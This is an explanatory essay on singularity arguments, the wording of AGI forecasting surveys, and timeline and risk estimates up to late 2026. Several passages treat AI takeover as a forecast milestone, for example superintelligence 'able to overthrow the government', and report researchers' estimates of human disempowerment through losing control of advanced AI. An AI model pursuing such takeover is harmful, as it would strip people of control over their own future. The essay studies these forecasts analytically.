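# Whether the technological singularity is an urgent priority when experts disagree about its timing and danger

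## What the question asks

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines improve machines so fast that people can no longer predict or follow the changes to human life. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it was discussed mostly by science fiction writers, futurists and a few mathematicians and computer scientists. It is now a policy question. Some experts expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over its own development within a year or two and call this an emergency. Others expect it decades from now, or never, and would put the effort into other problems.

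Much of this disagreement is hard to follow because people use the same words, including "singularity," for different things.

### Where the idea comes from

The basic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In his best-known line, Good called this machine "the last invention that man need ever make," as long as it is obedient enough to explain how people can control it. Later writers often leave out this condition when they quote him.

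Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He also considered it urgent to build one, because he believed human survival depended on doing so early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the idea in a 1983 magazine article and developed it ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. His main concern was that human models of the future would stop working once something smarter than people drove events, and he described science fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future." He allowed for several routes, including computer networks, brain-computer interfaces and biological enhancement as well as AI. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He also said it might never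 happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, computer hardware could stall well short of the brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a future period of technological change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed." Kurzweil argues from long trends that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He thinks people miss this because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He expected computers to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and the singularity to follow around 2045, which became the most famous date for it.

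Kurzweil's 2045 date comes from arithmetic about hardware, which AI Impacts reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil put the computing capacity of all living human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, and his trend lines implied that $1,000 would buy that much by the mid-2040s. The world would then be spending at least $10¹² a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, so each year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. AI Impacts found no clear reason why that multiple should mark the singularity. By the same arithmetic, new hardware would equal all human brains in the early 2030s, which already sounds disruptive. The date is therefore much less firm than it looks, though Kurzweil stood by it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). That book describes the event as a merger, in which people connect their brains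 to AI and multiply their own intelligence.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to pick a premise to reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline:

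1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will come soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will come soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. A lasting pause, meaning a deliberate halt to some or all work on more capable AI, would be a defeater.

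Chalmers deliberately set loose time limits. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, although he gave it better than even odds before 2100. His argument could be sound and still give no guidance on whether anyone should act this decade.

### Which claim is in dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and early advocate of the intelligence explosion, sorted these writers into schools with different theses in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Kurzweil claims that technological change accelerates because each advance speeds up the next, so the recent past is a poor guide to the near future. Vinge claims that we can't predict what a superhuman mind will do, just as you can't know where a chess computer will move unless you play as well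 as it does. Good claims that smarter minds get better at making minds smarter, which creates a feedback loop.

The claims support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable after machines overtake people, which Vinge denied. They also assume that smarter machines would not speed up the trend, which contradicts Good.

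Today's dispute is mainly about the feedback loop usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in ability that would result if each gain made the next one come sooner. Chalmers gives an extreme case in which a machine takes two years to design a successor that runs twice as fast. The successor takes one year to do the same, the next machine takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many generations, but a process could stop far short of that and still go well beyond human ability.

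Real research includes slower steps. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates a feedback loop in which AI improves software from loops in which it also improves chip design and chip manufacture. The main delay in the software loop is training new models, while expanding chip manufacture requires building factories.

Someone can expect very capable AI and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the further claim that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it caused a break in human history.

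People sometimes take Vinge's point about prediction as a reason to do nothing. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* answers with the example of a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive trigger. The result would clearly be devastating, even though nobody can know when the bomb will go off.

### Milestones and forecasts

Most forecasts concern milestones on the way to a singularity, and the definitions differ enough to change the answers.

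Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most mental work, but there is no agreed test for it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do." *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this wording and several rival definitions. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems from 0 to 100 percent on tests adapted from human psychological tests. Under this definition, exceptional ability in one area cannot make up for failure in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems they tested in 2025 knew a great deal but did not qualify because they had serious gaps, notably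 in long-term memory.

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The full instructions, reprinted in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility instead of adoption. The milestone could therefore arrive while most people still had their jobs. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports an earlier poll, from 2012 and 2013, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for an easier milestone, machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Any comparison of dates from the two surveys needs to mention this difference.

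Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every mental task. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked when it would arrive and offered four answers: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. Someone who thought it would probably take 50 years, but saw a 10 percent chance of it within 10, could only tick "more than 25 years," so the survey would not record that 10 percent chance.

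A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. It is best given as the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year. A person's median forecast is the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

A hypothetical forecaster writing in December 2026 gives high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 25 percent by 2035, 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. The remaining 20 percent covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. Her median is 2050, so a newspaper could fairly report that she expects it around then, but that report would leave out the 10 percent chance she gives to the next three years and the 25 percent chance she gives to the next nine. A forecaster who gave only a 1 percent chance by 2035 could have the same median and might well give very different advice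 about what to do now. Actual forecasts can also combine a distant median with some chance of early arrival. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a combined estimate of 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047.

A group's median is the middle answer, and it can mislead in another way. If five people give personal medians of 2028, 2030, 2050, 2090 and never, the group's median is 2050, which only one of them chose.

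### Five questions, and three kinds of claim

Arguments about the singularity often slide between five questions:

1. Will it happen?
2. When?
3. How dangerous would it be?
4. Can anything people do now help?
5. Does it deserve resources ahead of other problems?

The singularity's timing, its danger and what can be done about it are largely separate questions, so even a grave danger could leave nothing useful to do. Vinge and Kurzweil both expected machines to match or pass human intelligence by about 2030. Kurzweil mainly expected human powers to grow, with some added capacity for destruction, while Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. Vinge also doubted that anyone could do much to stop the change. He argued that laws against building such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first, although people might still influence the conditions in which the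 change began.

The last question depends on the difference between importance, which is how much is at stake, and priority, which is a claim on money, skilled people and political attention ahead of other uses. In commentaries on Chalmers's 2010 paper, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important topics, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that one topic's being more important does not make another unimportant, and that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. This is a good reply about importance, but it barely addresses priority, because a hundred people are a tiny share of the world's resources. The computer scientist Sameer Singh does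 address priority in Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, where he worries that money for AGI and its long-term effects draws attention from AI's present failures, such as racist and inaccurate output. He could be right about that even if Chalmers is right that the singularity deserves some study.

A problem is urgent to the extent that acting later would be worse than acting now, so something can matter enormously without being urgent. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow path on which people work for fifty years alongside machines of roughly human ability, and superintelligence arrives only around 2190. On that path, planning for it today would achieve little, since people in 2070 would be far better equipped to plan.

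Urgency depends on both the date of arrival and lead time, which is how long a measure takes to work. Subtracting the lead time from the arrival date gives the latest useful year to start. Suppose two people both expect superintelligence in 2045 but disagree about whether preparing for it is urgent. One thinks reliable methods of control will take eighteen years to develop, so work must start by 2027. The other thinks researchers can learn little until they have much more advanced systems to study, and that five years of work would then be enough, so she would wait until 2040.

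People who disagree about timing can also agree about when to act. Suppose one official expects superintelligence in 2029 and wants emergency reporting rules, which would take two years to set up. Another expects it in 2060 and wants an international inspection system, which she thinks would take more than thirty years to negotiate and build. Both want to start in 2027.

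## When researchers and forecasters expect it

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of very capable AI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. In April and May, the median answer from one expert panel was 2050. By November, several well-known forecasters either thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027 or gave something similar a good chance. These experts and forecasters do disagree, but by less than the dates suggest, because they were answering different questions.

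### Surveys of AI researchers

For their poll in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 (31 percent) answered. One group had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes its members as committed to making general intelligence the field's goal again. Another consisted of 100 of the most cited living AI researchers. The other two were attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI and members of the Greek association for AI. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of machines that could carry out most human professions.

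The median date for a 50 percent chance of reaching the first milestone was 2040 among the AGI conference attendees and 2050 among the highly cited researchers. This gap is fairly small, and at the 10 percent level it shrank to two years (2022 and 2024). The groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of the first milestone. The median answer was 90 percent among the conference attendees and 50 percent among the highly cited researchers.

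The poll's overall median of 2040 is weighted toward the enthusiasts. About 65 percent of the AGI attendees replied, compared with 29 percent of the highly cited researchers, so the attendees supplied 72 of the 170 answers. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom also left out of their averages anyone who answered "never." For the 90 percent question that was 28 people, about one in six, so the published date of 2075 is earlier than the group as a whole expected.

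A much larger survey followed in October 2023. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, took part. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, the team paid respondents and described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress." Some bias remained because, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, people who had taken their first degrees in Asia were less likely than average to respond and expected human-level AI earlier. If everyone had responded, the predicted date might have been slightly earlier.

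The survey respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* knew a great deal about AI, but only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

Grace's team had also asked about high-level machine intelligence in 2016 and 2022. Respondents in 2023 gave it a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The date for an even chance had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the first two surveys. It then moved to 2047 within fourteen months, during which ChatGPT was launched.

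The 10 percent figure is an average of all respondents' probabilities, so a minority can produce it. If one respondent in five gave a 50 percent chance by 2027 and the rest gave zero, the average would still be 10 percent. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Both the fitting and the averaging involve choices that another analyst could make differently, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.

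AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents. The full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought." Even this survey predates the November 2026 forecasts by almost two years, so it can't show how ordinary AI researchers have reacted to recent events.

### The expert panel of spring 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It was part of the institute's monthly survey of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts).

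The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. This standard is in some respects easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence, because a system could qualify even if it couldn't do physical work and cost more than the people it outperforms.

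However, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, not when such a system would exist. It then asked in which year they expected this agreement, supposing it happened. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance and the year 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 80 percent and 2047.

Panelists might not agree that AGI has arrived until well after it has. Suppose a system meets the definition in 2035, but panelists spend four years arguing about whether it outperforms good lawyers and good managers. The correct answer to the institute's question would then be 2039. A panelist who expects her colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI has arrived should therefore give a later date than she expects for AGI itself, even if she expects AGI soon. A delay of several years seems quite possible, given how much experts still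 argue about what counts as AGI. In principle, an impressive system could also persuade the panel too early.

The dates also leave out the 20 percent chance that the panel does not agree this century. With an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes this century, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). By the same calculation, the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. The experts' median forecast also gives a 25 percent chance of agreement by 2039 if it comes this century, or about 20 percent overall. The overall figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.

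The institute also asked how AI in 2040 would compare with other technologies, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. Level 10 is probably the nearest thing to a singularity in any of these surveys, though it isn't defined as one. Both groups had raised their overall estimates of AI's impact since the summer of 2025, though most participants had changed theirs only a little.

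### Forecasts made in November 2026

In the fall of 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. Several forecasters then revised their predicted dates.

The AI Futures Project made one of the largest revisions. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

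The group had previously moved in the other direction. By the summer of 2026 it estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Part of the apparent delay is statistical. As Todd points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the scenario showed the outcome its authors thought most likely, and their median was later. A forecaster who thinks 2027 is the most likely year but allows for long delays will have a median after 2027. The November post, whose full title says that the intelligence explosion will apparently happen in 2027 "after all," brought the group back to its original year.

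Lifland and colleagues estimated their new date in several ways. Extending the trend in how much users say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. Their own model gave February 2027 once they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. These dates agree fairly well, but much of the data comes from a single company, so they don't independently confirm each other. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 percent chance. The group concluded that the model had been wrong but couldn't firmly establish why. The date could well move again, in either direction.

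Other forecasters were less confident about 2027 but still took it seriously. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, saw a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year, as the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under," in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). He thought some people were overreacting to METR's report, and that many of them should have updated their forecasts months before. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He was previously better known for arguing that current models lack basic learning abilities.

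The AI researcher Ege Erdil is more skeptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, he gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. The two agreed that this difference in probability was not huge, though a summary of their positions could easily read "2027 against 2040" because Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

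Erdil is further from the spring panel than those headline dates suggest. He gives a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, while the panel's median answers imply about the same chance of agreed AGI by 2039. The milestones differ, and Erdil's is arguably harder to reach. He counts as a skeptic among the forecasters of November 2026, but his forecast would have been among the earlier ones on a typical expert panel six months before.

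News coverage can hide this kind of detail. On November 19 Defense One ran Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), with the claim in its headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year." Kokotajlo, Christiano and Mowshowitz could all accept that claim, although their probabilities differ a good deal.

The main figures are as follows.

| Source | Date of forecast | Who answered | Milestone | Result |
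|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups (31% response) | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | October 2023 | 2,778 AI authors in all (15% response); 1,714 on this question | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
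| Same survey | October 2023 | 774 of the same authors | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Standing panel of experts and superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
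| Same post | November 10, 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 16, 2026 | Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Mowshowitz | November 18, 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November 24, 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
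| Patel | November 27, 2026 | Ege Erdil | AI beyond any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Same conversation | November 27, 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |

### Why the answers differ

Some of the spread comes from who is answering. Grace's team invited every author it could find at certain venues, whatever they thought about the future. The forecasters of November 2026 were people who think about this question for a living, not a sample of the field, and four of the forecasts in the table reached the public through the same podcast. Someone who considers the subject silly is unlikely to publish a date. The forecasters may still be right, since they have examined the evidence much more closely than most survey respondents. But a cluster of early dates in one month is poor evidence of what the field believes, and Mowshowitz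 himself notes that there are many skeptics.

A similar pattern appears on Metaculus, a website where volunteers choose which questions to forecast. According to Grace and colleagues, its median forecast for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and had fallen to 2031 by 2025. Both dates are earlier than the 2047 estimate from their own survey.

The milestones also differ. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, including physical ones, so it would require much better robots, while a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research. If recursive self-improvement works as the AI Futures Project expects, AI that can do research would soon gain the other skills, and the date of research automation is the one that matters. Most researchers in the 2023 survey seem to have had a slower process in mind, and for many of them 2047 would be the start of a long transition. Their median answer gave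 a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years.

However, Grace's team also asked respondents about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct.

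Other people who talk about timelines mean different events. Mowshowitz distinguishes when a system with certain abilities will exist from when it will affect the physical world, and both from the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come well before most people notice anything unusual, or well after the first superhuman system is built.

The wording of the question also affects forecasts. The best evidence for this is in the table's two rows for 2023. Grace's team asked one random subset of respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another the same question about every *occupation*. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

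The forecasts for tasks and occupations are hard to reconcile. Jobs consist of tasks, including coordinating other tasks and dealing with surprises. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. Instead it was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps, of 75 and 104 years.

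Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but there are some clues in the questionnaire. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then think of a job that would be among the last to become automatable and give a date for that. People who have just imagined the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than people thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That might explain some of the difference, but probably not all seven decades.

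A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the probability that machines would reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. Although these are two ways of asking for the same information, the first group put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, in about 2057, and the second group put it 17 years away, in about 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

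The surveys are still useful. Because Grace's team kept the wording almost identical from year to year, the thirteen-year shift from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey reflects a real change of opinion, even if neither date is very reliable. The early end of the forecasts also varied less than the middle. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the 50 percent date by 69 years but the 10 percent date by only ten, from 2027 to 2037. The surveys are therefore more useful for deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival than for estimating the most likely date.

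### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI has a long history of predictions whose dates proved too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many more, and they are a good reason to be suspicious of confident dates.

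The list is also one-sided, partly because the site collects failures and partly because a forecast of "not for a century" or "never" can fail only when human-level AI arrives. Until then, every settled forecast about the date will be one that was too early, such as a forecast of human-level AI by 1985, however good or bad forecasters are in general. Many experts were cautious. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent said in more than 50 years and another 41 percent said never, according to figures that Müller and Bostrom reprinted.

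Narrower milestones give a fairer test because AI has now reached many of them, and recent forecasts of these have mostly erred by being too late. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think met the gold-medal standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42. One such miss proves little, since about one in every 43 events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen, but researchers also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems. In the December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the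 Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, that estimate was about 28 years too late, almost exactly as far off as Simon and Newell's prediction about chess, which was too early.

Todd found the same tendency in other kinds of forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

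The spring panel, which gave 2050 for AGI, also made short-range forecasts, and these began to look too low even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts to forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

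Todd judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated recent progress the most, while AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

The AI Forecast Ledger is much less favorable to prominent optimists. By September 2026 it had graded five well-known predictions, and only the one about the olympiad had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about AI writing 90 percent of code. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. When something predicted for six months' time happens after fifteen, the Ledger records a miss, while Todd would call it a modest error. The Ledger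 also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and five is a very small sample. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his scorecard also supports his own earlier position.

Forecasters' recent errors are a better reason to revise some long-range dates than others. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks and in mathematics, and the growth of its revenue, but most correctly expected it to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Automating AI research looks more like the areas they underestimated, since much of the work is mathematics and code that a computer can check, so the record is a fairly good reason to bring that date forward. It is a weaker reason to bring forward the date when machines could do every job, which depends on robots and on many kinds of work that are harder to test.

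## How dangerous and how pressing experts say it is

Most AI researchers in the largest survey thought advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but most also saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A large majority wanted society to put more into AI safety research. However, respondents generally did not think that working on a central long-term safety problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. The answers about danger therefore do not settle how high a priority the problem should be, although people often quote them as if they did.

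### What AI researchers expect

In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent.

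Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

Grace's team also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," with a different wording for each of three groups. Of those asked whether future AI advances would cause this, 47 percent gave a chance of at least 10 percent. The figure was 41 percent when the question covered only the next 100 years, and 51 percent when it specified that people would be unable to control advanced AI. The often-quoted range of 38 to 51 percent comes from these three questions and the earlier one about five outcomes.

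The answers aren't entirely consistent. Respondents gave higher estimates for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI by any route, but the first can't be more likely because it is only one of those routes. The difference is small enough that chance could explain it. People may also take a disaster more seriously when the question includes a cause.

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than those in 2022 did, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. The median was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

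Researchers also worried about less extreme harms. Grace's team asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 percent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. For AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73 percent. The question did not separate how likely a scenario was from how disastrous it would be, so these figures don't show that researchers considered misinformation worse than extinction.

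The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was also fairly optimistic in spring 2026. On it, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. But someone can expect a positive effect overall and still see a 10 percent chance of disaster.

### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

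Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to fill it in. He is quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* as saying that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. In his view, almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

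Dietterich is right that the question about five outcomes gives a conditional probability. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10 percent chance of disaster if they do, would answer 10 percent, although her overall estimate is 5 percent. The three questions about extinction did not ask respondents to assume that the machines would exist, yet the answers were slightly higher, so the assumption can't explain most of the result. But everyone who answered those questions also received the conditional one, which may have influenced their answers.

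Simply asking people for the probability of extinction could also raise their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. Grace and her colleagues accept that AI researchers may be prone to the same effect, though training in statistics might protect them somewhat.

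Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, and that such vague talk distracts people from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply.

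Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She did not think this should exclude other topics, and said the different concerns together are a reason for caution. Some critics also pointed to her organization's funding from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has campaigned on AI risk. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction.

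On Mitchell's point about seniority, researchers with at least 1,000 citations did respond less often, at 69 percent of the average rate, but seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. The absence of ethics conferences from the survey is a stronger objection, because people who study AI's present effects might well rank the dangers differently.

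Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. He was almost certainly right, since Grace's team estimated that the whole survey would take the median respondent 16 minutes. The results are good evidence that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is.

### Lower and higher estimates

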